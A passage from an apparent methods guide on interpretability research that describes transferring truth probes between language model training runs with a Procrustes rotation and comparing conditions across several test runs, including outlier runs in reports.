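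An optional fifth step tests whether the runs encode truth in the same way. The researcher uses ordinary text to fit a Procrustes rotation between an exploratory run and each test run, then applies it to transfer the exploratory run's probe to the test run. If the transferred probe does about as well as each run's own, both the information and its direction recur. If only the runs' own probes do well, the recipe reliably produces models that encode truth, but they may arrange it differently.

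To compare two conditions, the researcher applies the same fixed hypothesis to several test runs of each and compares the two sets of numbers. The report should include a run like the one at 0.02 along with the others. Anyone who plans to use that particular model also needs to test it separately on new statements, because the average of the other runs can't show what it encodes.
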